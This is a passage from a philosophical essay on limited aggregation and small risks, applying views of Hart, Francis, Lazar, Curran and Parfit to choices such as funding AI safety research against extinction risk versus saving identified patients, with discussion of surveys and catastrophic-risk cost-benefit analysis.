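Now suppose the hospital can help either the death and paraplegia groups or the limb and finger groups, but not both pairs. Whichever pair it chooses, it helps two groups that lost in one row of the table. Every version of limited aggregation must therefore reject what Hart calls Weak Additivity, the principle that two winning groups still win when combined.

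Hart thinks this principle often fails when the things combined affect one another. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose, because the other team plays well together. In the hospital, combining the groups brings the fingers into competition with a death, to which they are irrelevant, so Match by Closeness favours the death and the paraplegias.

Horton objects that the rescuer's arm span could then decide whom she should save. Suppose she chooses between the groups in the first row of the table by pressing one button from each of two pairs. If she can reach only one pair at a time, she should save the limbs and then the fingers, but with longer arms she could press both buttons at once and help the two losing groups. Hart replies that the rescuer should treat the choices separately if they are independent and together if one restricts the other, whether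 or not she presses the buttons at the same time.

This means that her arms no longer matter, but the underlying difficulty remains. When the choices are independent, the rescuer has four combinations to choose from and should save the limbs and the fingers. Linking the buttons removes two combinations that she would not have chosen anyway, yet she should now prevent the death and the paraplegias instead. A supporter of limited aggregation can accept this, since relevance already depends on which claims compete, but that reply will not persuade someone who finds such dependence arbitrary.

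Choices among three or more groups are harder still. Van Gils cites an argument by Johanna Privitera about whether people with the weakest claims should withdraw them. In a choice between two groups, withdrawing helps the person with the strongest claim. But if there is also a middle group, withdrawing may only lead the rescuer to help that group, whose claims are not strong enough to require it. Van Gils knows of no good answer and concludes that limited aggregation works only for choices between two groups.

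### A tiny risk for millions and one person's paralysis

As van Gils presents it, Tadros's view compares harms that people will suffer if nobody helps them. Applying it to risk requires a separate account of how strong a claim against a risk is, and Francis's three kinds of strength can provide one.

Suppose a health service can either save one patient from certain death or pay for a programme that would remove a one-in-ten-million chance of death from each of six million people and save one other person from paralysis. Let a death have a strength of 100 and paralysis 50, and let a claim be relevant if its power to count is at least a tenth of the power to silence that it faces.

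The six million small risks have a total weight of 60 (six million times 0.00001). On the standard ex ante reading, they are irrelevant to a certain death, so only the paralysis counts against it, and the service should save the patient (100 against 50). On Francis's view, the small risks also count, so the service should choose the programme (110 against 100). Neither benefit alone would have been enough. It makes no difference here whether the service tests claims against the strongest on the other side, against the strongest in the whole choice, or one by one, since every claim is relevant to every other.

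Suppose that saving the patient would also spare 5,000 people a headache, with a total weight of 50. The person facing paralysis can silence the headaches, but none of the six million people at risk can, because each has a power to silence of only 0.00001. The headaches are therefore irrelevant under Francis's third clause, and the programme still has the greater total weight, 110 to 100.

If the programme instead protected another five million people from the same small risk and nobody from paralysis, its total weight would still be 110. But no claim on its side would silence the headaches, so the service should save the patient, whose side would have a total weight of 150.

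In the version with paralysis, the outcome depends on how the service tests relevance:

| Test of relevance | What happens to the headaches | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest claim on the other side | The paralysis silences them | Programme |
| Strongest claim in the whole choice | The patient's own claim silences them | Programme |
| Claim by claim, pairing claims with similar expected losses | They cancel five million of the small risks | Patient |
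| Claim by claim, pairing claims with similar possible harms | They are irrelevant to what remains of the paralysis | Programme |

The last two rows apply Hart's rule of matching the closest claims. The paralysis is closest to the patient's death in expected loss, and the small risks are closest to the headaches. The paralysis cancels half of the patient's claim, and the headaches cancel most of the small risks. The million small risks that remain have a total weight of 10, against the patient's remaining 50.

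If closeness is judged by the worst that could happen, the small risks are closest to the patient's death, because they are also risks of death. They cancel 60 of the patient's 100, and the paralysis cancels the other 40. A fifth of the paralysis claim is left, and headaches are too slight to count against it. Hart's rule assumes that each claim has a single strength for judging closeness, so anyone who combines it with Francis's view must say which kind of strength to use.

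## A one-in-a-billion cut in AI extinction risk under each view

Human extinction is the extreme case of a shared risk. Suppose a donor can fund safety research that reduces by one in a billion the chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive. With the same money, she could save five people from certain death. The case leaves out future generations and treats her donation as a single act instead of as part of a larger programme.

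If the average person has forty years (about 1.26 billion seconds) left to live, the research adds about 1.3 seconds to each person's expected lifespan. On the scale where a death counts for 100 and a headache for 0.01, this gain is worth 0.0000001, or a hundred-thousandth of a headache. Eight billion such gains add up to 800, the equivalent of eight deaths, while saving the five people is worth 500. But if the donor funds the research, five people will die, and the chance that it saves anyone is only one in a billion.

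Now suppose the risks are independent. Everyone relies on a medical device controlled by AI, and each device has a separate one-in-a-billion chance of killing its user. The donor can pay to remove the fault, and each person still gains 1.3 seconds of life expectancy if she does. If she doesn't, the expected number of deaths is still eight, but there is now a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one person will die and an 81 per cent chance that more than five will.

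### Five lives against eight expected deaths

| View | Shared risk of extinction | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Cut the risk | Remove the risks |
| Ex ante reading | Save the five | Save the five |
| Ex post, only if a death is certain | Save the five | Save the five |
| Ex post, someone's claim | Save the five | Remove the risks |
| Ex post, outcome by outcome, testing relevance before discounting | Cut the risk | Remove the risks |
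| Ex post, outcome by outcome, testing relevance after discounting | Save the five | Save the five, if each possible set of victims is a separate outcome |
| Ex post, actual victim | Cut the risk if this will in fact prevent extinction, and otherwise save the five | Remove the risks if more than five people would in fact die |
| Lazar's Hybrid II | Cut the risk | Remove the risks |
| Francis's view | Cut the risk | Remove the risks |

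On the ex ante reading, each person's claim against extinction is a billionth as strong as a claim against certain death, so none of the eight billion claims counts. The cut could be far larger without changing this. If a claim must be at least one-hundredth as strong as the competing claim to be relevant, the donor should save one person from certain death rather than cut the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, even though the cut would avert 72 million expected deaths.

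Frick could appeal to reasons of well-being to avoid the conclusion in the larger example, but those reasons probably would not change his answer in the smaller one. The research in the smaller example would save only 1.6 times as many lives in expectation as the alternative, and Frick thinks the employer should rescue Jones even though safety improvements would save twice as many.

Steuwer's version of the ex ante reading is harder to apply because he discounts claims for objective chance but not for ignorance. If it is already settled whether the research will prevent extinction, either all eight billion people have a full claim or none does, and the donor doesn't know which. His treatment of unknown victims assumes that a definite person is certain to die, so it doesn't cover cases where the donor is unsure whether there are any victims.

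The someone's-claim view treats the two kinds of risk differently, as it did with the guns and the gas. In an extinction, the strongest claim is still only 0.0000001. With the faulty devices, the person who fares worst has a claim of 99.97, the next has 99.7, and the tenth has 28. These ten claims alone total more than 750, which exceeds the 500 for the five people. Walen would probably save the five in the shared-risk case too, for the same reason he would probably save the Texans. Francis thinks Otsuka might go by the expected number of deaths instead, but adds that Otsuka does not discuss cases with only a small chance that anyone dies.

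Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information gives no answer in either case, because a fully informed donor's choice would depend on what was going to happen. When the risk is shared, she would almost always save the five, but she would fund the research if it was going to prevent extinction. With independent risks, she would protect the device users only if more than five of them were going to die.

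The order of the steps matters most on the outcome-by-outcome view. Someone who tests relevance first considers the one-in-a-billion outcome in which the research prevents extinction. There, eight billion full claims compete with five, and all of them are relevant. Discounting the eight billion afterwards still leaves 800 against 500. Someone who discounts first reduces each of the eight billion claims to almost nothing before testing its relevance.

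Under Hybrid II, each of the five starts with a protected claim. Lazar thinks nobody has to accept even a 50 per cent chance of death to prevent ten expected deaths, so presumably nobody has to accept certain death to prevent eight. The eight billion have no protected claims, since anyone should accept a one-in-a-billion risk to save five people. But their possible deaths are relevant to the claims of the five, and once discounted and added up they come to 800, which defeats those claims. The donor can then decide by total expected well-being and fund the research. Under Hybrid I, expected deaths cannot defeat a claim, so she must save the five.

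Francis reaches the same answer more directly. Each person's claim has a weight of only 0.0000001, but its power to count is 100, because the harm at stake is death.

So the cut is irrelevant on views where a claim's strength depends on each person's chance of death or on the chance that anyone dies. It is relevant on views where the size of the possible harm determines relevance, but even then other claims can outweigh it. If the money could save nine people instead of five, their claims would total 900, and the donor should save them under both Hybrid II and Francis's view.

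### Headaches in place of the five lives

Suppose the money would cure headaches instead of saving lives. On the ex ante reading, a person with a headache has a claim 100,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to the cut in extinction risk, so the donor should cure one headache rather than avert eight expected deaths. The someone's-claim view implies the same.

This result rests on a reasonable comparison between two individuals. Francis cites an estimate of roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. Driving to buy a stranger aspirin therefore carries a risk of killing someone that is about a hundred times the risk each person faces here, and most people think the drive is permissible. But it seems wrong to conclude that one headache should take priority over a danger to eight billion people.

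| View | Number of headaches that would outweigh the cut |
|---|---|
| Ex ante reading; someone's claim | 1 |
| Full aggregation; Hybrid II; Francis's view; outcome by outcome, comparing claims only within each outcome | More than 80,000 |
| Outcome by outcome, comparing undiscounted claims across all outcomes | No number |
| Expected value theory, if all headaches together are less than a thousandth as bad as one death | No number |

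On Francis's view, the claims against extinction are relevant but can exclude almost no competing claims. If a claim is relevant whenever it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim it competes with, each of the eight billion claims against extinction can exclude only harms less than a millionth as bad as a headache. All the headaches therefore count, and more than 80,000 of them outweigh the cut. This number depends on the invented scale, on which one death equals 10,000 headaches. If a death equalled a billion headaches, outweighing the cut would take more than eight billion headaches, but some number would be enough on any such scale.

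Hybrid II gives the same number because nobody on either side has a protected claim, so the donor can compare the totals. The same was true in the case of the 800 New Yorkers and the headaches.

Both views therefore produce the same cycle as the choice between Ted, the 800 New Yorkers and the people with headaches, except that the five replace Ted and the extinction risk replaces the lottery.

The views in the last two rows of the table avoid the cycle, but they have different drawbacks. If a possible death makes headaches irrelevant no matter how unlikely it is, even a one-in-a-quintillion chance of preventing extinction takes priority over every headache in the world. Expected value theory with a limit on the total weight of headaches is less extreme. With eight billion lives at stake and a limit equal to a thousandth of a death, headaches could outweigh the cut in extinction risk if it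 were smaller than about one in eight trillion.

### AI safety research or ten patients

*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) uses a choice of this kind to argue that scepticism about aggregation conflicts with longtermism, the view that we should focus on improving the lives of people in the very far future. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) develops the argument and answers two objections.

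In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients. He can instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes. The research would halve that risk. It would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment, but the chance that it saves anyone is only one in two million.

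The people at risk in this example are already alive, but Curran uses them to represent people in the far future. She assumes that future people have the same claims to help as anyone else, and she thinks these claims are usually weak only because we can do so little to change any one person's prospects. If she is right, people alive now also have weak claims when an act barely changes their chance of dying.

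Curran tests relevance on the ex ante reading with a version of Voorhoeve's duty of rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. Nobody else can help, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Most people would say he must cross, so a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a large one. Some people may feel differently about an abstract version in which Harry must enter a lottery with a tiny chance of death, but Curran gives more weight to the everyday case.

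The ex post reading often helps people whose individual risks are small, but it does not help here because the risk is shared. If the 100 million people faced independent risks, Curran accepts that on the ex post reading he should fund the research, since about 50 more people would die without it. In the actual choice, the catastrophe kills either all 100 million or nobody, so an ex post theorist has to discount each possible victim's claim to one two-millionth of its full strength, which makes it as weak as the ex ante claim.

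She supports this by asking how Arthur could justify himself to the ten patients. If the risks were independent, he could tell them that he expected to save about 50 other people. With a shared risk, he would have to admit that their deaths would almost certainly save nobody. Curran thinks expected deaths matter only to the extent that they reflect what we can reasonably expect to happen, which they don't when the risk is shared.

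### Objections about the size of the risk and the order of discounting

One objection is that Arthur's example begins with a very small risk, while some of the risks that worry longtermists may be large. Curran replies that what matters is how much an act reduces the risk. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9999999 per cent gives each person the same 1.3 seconds as cutting it from two in a billion to one in a billion.

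She allows that her argument does not apply to acts that have a high probability of affecting the far future, such as leaving money in trust. She also allows that if the initial risk is large, the people who face it have worse prospects, so we may have reason to give extra weight to helping them. That could strengthen the claims against extinction a little, but not enough to matter here. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying is still much better off than someone certain to die, and the extra weight would have to multiply a 1.3-second gain enormously for it to be relevant when compared with a whole life.

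The other objection, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, is that an ex post theorist could test relevance before discounting. The 100 million possible deaths would then be relevant to the ten patients' deaths and would outweigh them.

Curran responds with the example of an island that has one inhabitant. A new flight path over the island would greatly shorten many journeys but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on her. If we compare her death, without discounting it for its low probability, with the passengers' convenience, the convenience is irrelevant and airlines are not allowed to use the route. Curran thinks this would make the theory unworkably averse to risk.

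The island case shows that a tiny risk of death should not silence small benefits, but it leaves open whether such a risk should be relevant when someone else's life is at stake. On Francis's view, the islander's claim would count against a competing claim to be saved from death, but it is far too weak to silence the passengers' claims, so the airlines may use the route. Curran's reply therefore works only against theories that don't distinguish a claim's power to count from its power to silence other claims.

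Curran's argument also fails against Hybrid II. She thinks the differences between versions of limited aggregation, including Lazar's, do not affect her cases. But if nobody has a duty to die to save ten strangers, then under Hybrid II the 50 expected deaths would defeat the ten patients' claims, and Arthur should fund the research.

### What Arthur can say to the patients

Francis, who cites Curran's earlier paper, rejects both standard readings. His individualist restriction conflicts with Curran's treatment of Arthur's choice. Each of the 100 million people has the same chance of death whether the risks are independent or shared. If one such person's claim is relevant to a patient's claim when the risks are independent, the restriction implies that it is also relevant when they are shared.

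Curran could deny that the individual's position is decisive, since Arthur can expect to save about 50 people in one case and nobody in the other. This difference gives the patients a reasonable complaint when the risk is shared. But anyone who dies because a government spent money preparing for an unlikely pandemic could make the same complaint. Francis gives pandemic preparations and civil defence against nuclear war as examples, and few people think governments should give these up whenever the money could save even a handful of patients.

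Curran acknowledges that her argument may rule out many existing efforts to reduce the danger from natural disasters, and that some readers will see this as a reason to accept more aggregation. She describes a bystander who can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man, but only by making all the passengers late. A plausible theory should require the bystander to stop the train however many passengers there are, and should also permit us to work on catastrophic risks. Curran suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

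Hybrid II and Francis's view seem to do both. The man's claim stops the passengers' claims from counting, because he is certain to die if the train goes on, while possible deaths in a catastrophe still count against the deaths of the ten patients. But these views also imply that enough late passengers could outweigh the same cut in catastrophic risk. Someone who finds that as unacceptable as letting the train kill the man has a reason to share Curran's suspicion.

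### A pill with a one-in-a-billion chance of death

A small survey offers some evidence of how people regard a risk of this size. In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) describe a question emailed to members of a French research centre in quantitative economics in February 1998. The members had to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal. Anyone who chose and swallowed a pill and survived would receive one million francs tax-free, then worth about $170,000.

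Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused the pill. In January 2009, the researchers asked 57 of them again, along with 63 newer members of the centre, and 77 of the 120 refused.

For someone with forty years left, swallowing the pill shortens expected life by about 1.3 seconds. Chanel and Chichilnisky report that studies usually value preventing a death at between $1.7 million and $7 million, which would make avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk worth less than a cent. By the same arithmetic, anyone who refused valued their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. Poor numeracy probably doesn't explain the refusals, since 84 per cent of the first group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that the people who refused were thinking about the frightening outcome and ignoring its probability.

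Fifteen of the 57 people who answered twice changed their minds, twelve of them from accepting to refusing. Nine of the fifteen had had children in the meantime. One person who now refused did not want to add even a tiny risk to the lives of two children. Another person, who now accepted, had realised that everyday life involves much bigger risks without such a large reward.

Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that a person who is sufficiently averse to risk could refuse while valuing their life within the usual range rather than at trillions. Their calculation is only a rough guide because it treats a life as a sum of money added to a person's wealth. They also report that some respondents would have refused however small the chance of death, which ordinary expected utility theory cannot explain. Others would have accepted for enough money, and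 three people told the researchers that the amount was not big enough.

Taken at face value, the refusals suggest that many people do not regard a one-in-a-billion chance of death as trivial. But the respondents were colleagues at one workplace, and the choice was hypothetical. Very small probabilities are also hard to study with surveys. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, note that people's answers often vary too little with the size of a risk reduction, possibly because the reductions are too small to mean much to them.

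The question also differs from the donor's choice because it asked people to take on a new risk for money, while the donor would remove a risk that people already face. People often demand much more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, and Chanel and Chichilnisky acknowledge this gap as a limitation of such studies.

The survey also didn't test whether the risk is relevant to someone else's death. A respondent could refuse to swallow the pill for a million francs and still think she must swallow it to save a dying child, just as Harry must cross the road. To test that, the researchers would have had to offer to save a stranger's life instead of offering money.

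## Counting one contribution or the whole programme

The donor who cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion adds 1.3 seconds to each person's life expectancy, and on the ex ante reading that gives nobody a serious claim. But other people also give money to AI safety or spend their careers on it, and governments could pay for much more. Everyone who benefits from her gift also benefits from the other contributions, so it is unclear whether we should test the effect of her gift or the effect of the whole programme.

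The risk that a person faces from AI differs from the part of it that a programme of safety work could remove, and both differ from the part that one career or donation removes. The figures in this table are invented and use a scale where a claim to be saved from certain death counts for 100.

| Quantity | Hypothetical size | Effect on someone with forty years left | Strength of claim, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
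| Risk of death from AI | 1 in 20 | 2 years | 5 |
| Cut from the whole programme | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 weeks | 0.1 |
| Cut from one career | 1 in 1 million | 21 minutes | 0.0001 |
| Cut from one donation | 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 seconds | 0.0000001 |

A million such donations make up the whole programme. Suppose each could instead save five people from certain death. Eight billion claims of 0.1 come to 800 million, while the claims of five million dying patients come to 500 million. A single donation gives the same ratio, 800 to 500, so if the ex ante reading gives a different answer for the whole programme, it is only because the small claims have become strong enough to count.

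If a claim must be at least a hundredth as strong as its competitor to count, the programme still doesn't count against a certain death. If a thousandth is enough, the programme counts and the donors should together fund it. Under the duty-of-rescue test, the answer depends on whether a person must run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to save a stranger. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States, which has 330 million people. At that rate, the average American runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying on the roads over about eight years. People would disagree about whether anyone has to accept that much danger to save a stranger.

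### Estimates of the risk and of what safety work achieves

Shulman and Thornley collect three estimates of the risk from AI, all much higher than one in a thousand. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. He combined a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith gave a figure above 10 per cent for the period before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment.

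These figures are weak evidence. Two are the judgements of individual authors, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with the wording of the question. All three are at least four years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. They also don't measure a living person's chance of death. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without killing everyone, and many people now alive will die of other causes before the century ends.

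There is even less evidence about what safety work achieves. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over that decade, and think 0.5 points a better estimate. To support the lower figure, they imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours and suggest, as a judgement rather than a measurement, that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

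Dividing the cost by the effect gives $400,000 for each one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, or $80,000 on their preferred estimate. Neither figure is a price for AI safety alone, because more than nine-tenths of the spending they list is for preventing pandemics. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance but do not estimate its effect separately.

The combined effect of several contributions may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Shulman and Thornley's illustration, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but both together would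 remove only three-quarters of a point. Similarly, suppose each of a million donations would cut the risk by one in a billion if nobody else gave. Together they might cut it by less than one in a thousand.

### Many contributions to the same people

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that tiny chances matter when they recur or affect many people. He allows that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But suppose that each of the many components in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If engineers ignored all such chances, there would soon be a catastrophe.

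Someone who limits aggregation can't accept all of Parfit's argument, because he multiplies the chance by the number of people, which is the step that limited aggregation restricts. But they can add up repeated risks when the same people bear them each time. In Dougherty's example, each antidote went to a new patient, so no patient's risk grew as the doctor went on. By contrast, someone who lives near the reactors is in more danger with every extra component, and someone alive today gains from every contribution to AI safety. Adding up a million gains of 1.3 seconds in one person's life does not combine different people's interests, so it is compatible with the separateness of persons.

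This also affects the comparison with headaches. On Francis's view and Lazar's Hybrid II, a little over 80,000 headaches outweigh the cut from one donation. For a million donations, it takes 80 billion headaches, or ten for every person alive. If everyone had an equal share, each person would be choosing between ten headaches and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, rather than weighing one person's headache against another person's death. Anyone who would much rather have the headaches should reject the invented scale, on which one death equals 10,000 headaches.

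### Drops of water

In Parfit's main example of tiny benefits, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from intense thirst, and a thousand helpers have a pint of water each. If the helpers pour their pints into a cart, the driver will share the water equally among the men. Each helper then gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. Each helper should obviously contribute, and in the book Parfit explains that this is because together the helpers can greatly relieve the men's thirst, and each knows that enough of the others will act.

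The helpers have no better use for their water, whereas the donor could save five lives. To make the cases more alike, suppose that one helper could carry her pint to a man whom the cart won't reach, but would spill a tenth of it on the way. The men would drink more in total if she used the cart. But without her pint, each man at the cart would have only a drop less, while the other man would have nothing to drink. It is hard to say she would be wrong to help him. Yet if all the helpers did the same for a thousand such men, the men waiting for the cart would get nothing and a tenth of the water would be wasted.

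In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups. He now thought each helper should contribute because of the total effect of her own pint. He argued that if there is already water in the cart, it makes no moral difference whether other people poured it in or it fell as rain. He also thought it difficult to say who belongs to the group. Only people whose contributions have some real effect should count as members, so we have to look at the effects of single acts anyway.

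Parfit's new explanation adds up a thousand drops for a thousand different men, which is what a supporter of limited aggregation wants to avoid. He replies in a footnote that the distribution is the same whether the helpers use the cart or each take a pint to one man, because every man ends up with a pint. But this is true only if everyone helps. If one helper keeps her water, the cart leaves every man a drop short, while separate deliveries leave one man with nothing. On the ex ante reading, the man with nothing has a much stronger complaint against her than any man who is a drop short. So someone who accepts that reading and wants the whole programme to count has to rely on the explanation Parfit gave up.

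In *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston thinks that Parfit's original appeal to groups commits him to treating mere participation as morally important, which conflicts with what Parfit says elsewhere. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers, but questions Parfit's claim that a pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. Her doubt matters less for AI safety, because it offers people a slightly better chance of survival rather than a slightly smaller pain. Parfit says it is not plausible to claim that a very small chance is not a chance.

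### What a patient can say to a donor

People address their claims to someone who has a choice to make. Suppose Ruth is one of the five patients. She can tell the donor that she will die without the money, whereas everyone else will lose only 1.3 seconds without the research. The donor may answer that if everyone thought like this, there would be no research. But the donor is deciding only about this gift. Parfit writes in his draft that when he asks what he should do, what other people do is part of the circumstances. Whatever the other donors decide, this gift changes each person's risk by one in a billion, and Ruth can fairly ask the donor to justify that choice.

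Judging the whole programme also requires deciding what belongs to it. The donor's gift is part of this year's spending on AI safety, but also part of all the work that people will ever do against catastrophes. Each person's claim appears stronger as the set grows. The same method could make driving look wrong, since an American's risk of dying on the roads is about 1 in 8,000 a year, even though a single journey adds almost nothing to it. Adding up the benefits of driving as well avoids this conclusion, because most people who bear the risk also travel by road and would lose more than they gained if nobody drove. For AI safety, adding up both sides means comparing the research with five million rescues instead of five.

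Judging each gift separately also has a drawback. If a million donors each save five people, each acts rightly on the ex ante reading. But together they leave eight billion people with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and the same theory might have required one agent with all the money to remove that risk. Similarly, each of Steuwer's counties may use a chemical that the state government may not use.

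Donors could avoid this by pooling their money in a fund that makes one decision for all of them. Campaigning for a government programme would not avoid it. If one donor's campaign has a one-in-a-million chance of cutting each person's risk of death by one in a thousand, it still lowers each person's risk by only one in a billion. On Francis's view and Hybrid II, these differences don't affect the choice between research and rescues, because the totals on both sides grow in proportion.

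### What a government should pay

A government can pay for a whole programme by itself. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should do so on the basis of cost-benefit analysis, which its agencies already use. These agencies estimate how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and use this to calculate the value of preventing one expected death.

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
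2. Across 330 million people, this prevents about 181,500 American deaths in expectation.
3. At $7 million for each death, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than the $400 billion cost.

This calculation adds up small benefits to millions of people, so a supporter of limited aggregation can't simply adopt it. But the adding up may be unnecessary. If all Americans shared the cost equally, each would pay about $1,200 for a benefit worth about $1,960. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, which reduces the $1,960 to about $1,570. If everyone valued their own safety at this rate, the package would be in each person's expected interest, and the ex ante Pareto principle would support it.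 In reality people pay different taxes and value safety differently, and the result is no more reliable than the guess of 0.1 percentage points.

Nobody would buy this protection on their own, because a donor who spent $400,000 at the average price would get less than a cent's worth of safety for herself. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem, because many people would benefit from a safer world but few would benefit personally from working to make it safer.

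The ex ante case for the programme is weaker if the money would otherwise pay for treating known patients. Suppose that a world government must choose, before anyone falls ill, between funding the research and funding five million future rescues, and that everyone is equally likely to need rescuing. The rescues give each person a 1 in 1,600 chance of being saved, while the research cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, so the research is better for everyone in expectation. If the government decides after the patients have fallen ill, however, each of them has a full claim against death.

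Under Frick's Decomposition Test, it then matters how officials spend the money. If they approve a million research grants one at a time, they must justify each grant to the five patients whom the same money could save that day, and on the ex ante reading they never can. If they commit the whole budget before anyone falls ill, they have only one act to justify, as in the one-button version of the medical experiments.

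### Kent's argument about shared risk

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses the fear, before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, that it could produce a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe limit. For each person, a risk of that size is about equal to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year.

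Kent multiplies the limit by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because a society should be averse to risk and should treat many deaths as at least proportionally worse than one. The figure of 120 is an upper limit, not an estimate. Kent accepts that the true risk may well have been zero, but the limit alone could not show that the experiment was safe.

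A shared risk is negligible by this standard only if the expected number of deaths is well below one. A one-in-a-billion risk to eight billion people fails, because the expected number of deaths is eight. Kent also compares the collider with nuclear waste, for which British policy requires operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it is below one in a million a year, even if the accident would kill only a few people. A consistent policy would require the annual risk of killing everyone to be far below one in a quadrillion.

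The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The ex ante reading and the someone's-claim view would both support him, since on either view nobody's claim against this shared risk is stronger than 0.000002. Kent's argument therefore works only for people who already think expected deaths matter when each person's risk is tiny. It also concerns imposing a new risk on people who have not agreed to it, which is usually harder to justify than failing to remove an existing one.

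The physicists also said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that their own limit does not support this. If the risk were 2 in 100 million every ten years, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in 500 million years would be about 63 per cent. The people at risk would change over time, but the mistake is the one Parfit attributed to engineers who ignore each component's small chance of failure.

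Separate institutions can together make the mistake of judging each risk on its own. Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Department of Energy opened a particle collider after one model had put the upper limit on the risk of destroying the Earth as high as one in 10,000. At the population Johnson uses, that limit amounts to about 700,000 expected deaths. Agencies decide whether their own experiments are safe enough, and courts rarely review these decisions. Johnson warns that as agencies carry out more large experiments, one may eventually cause a disaster, even if each agency correctly judges that its own experiment is very unlikely to do so.
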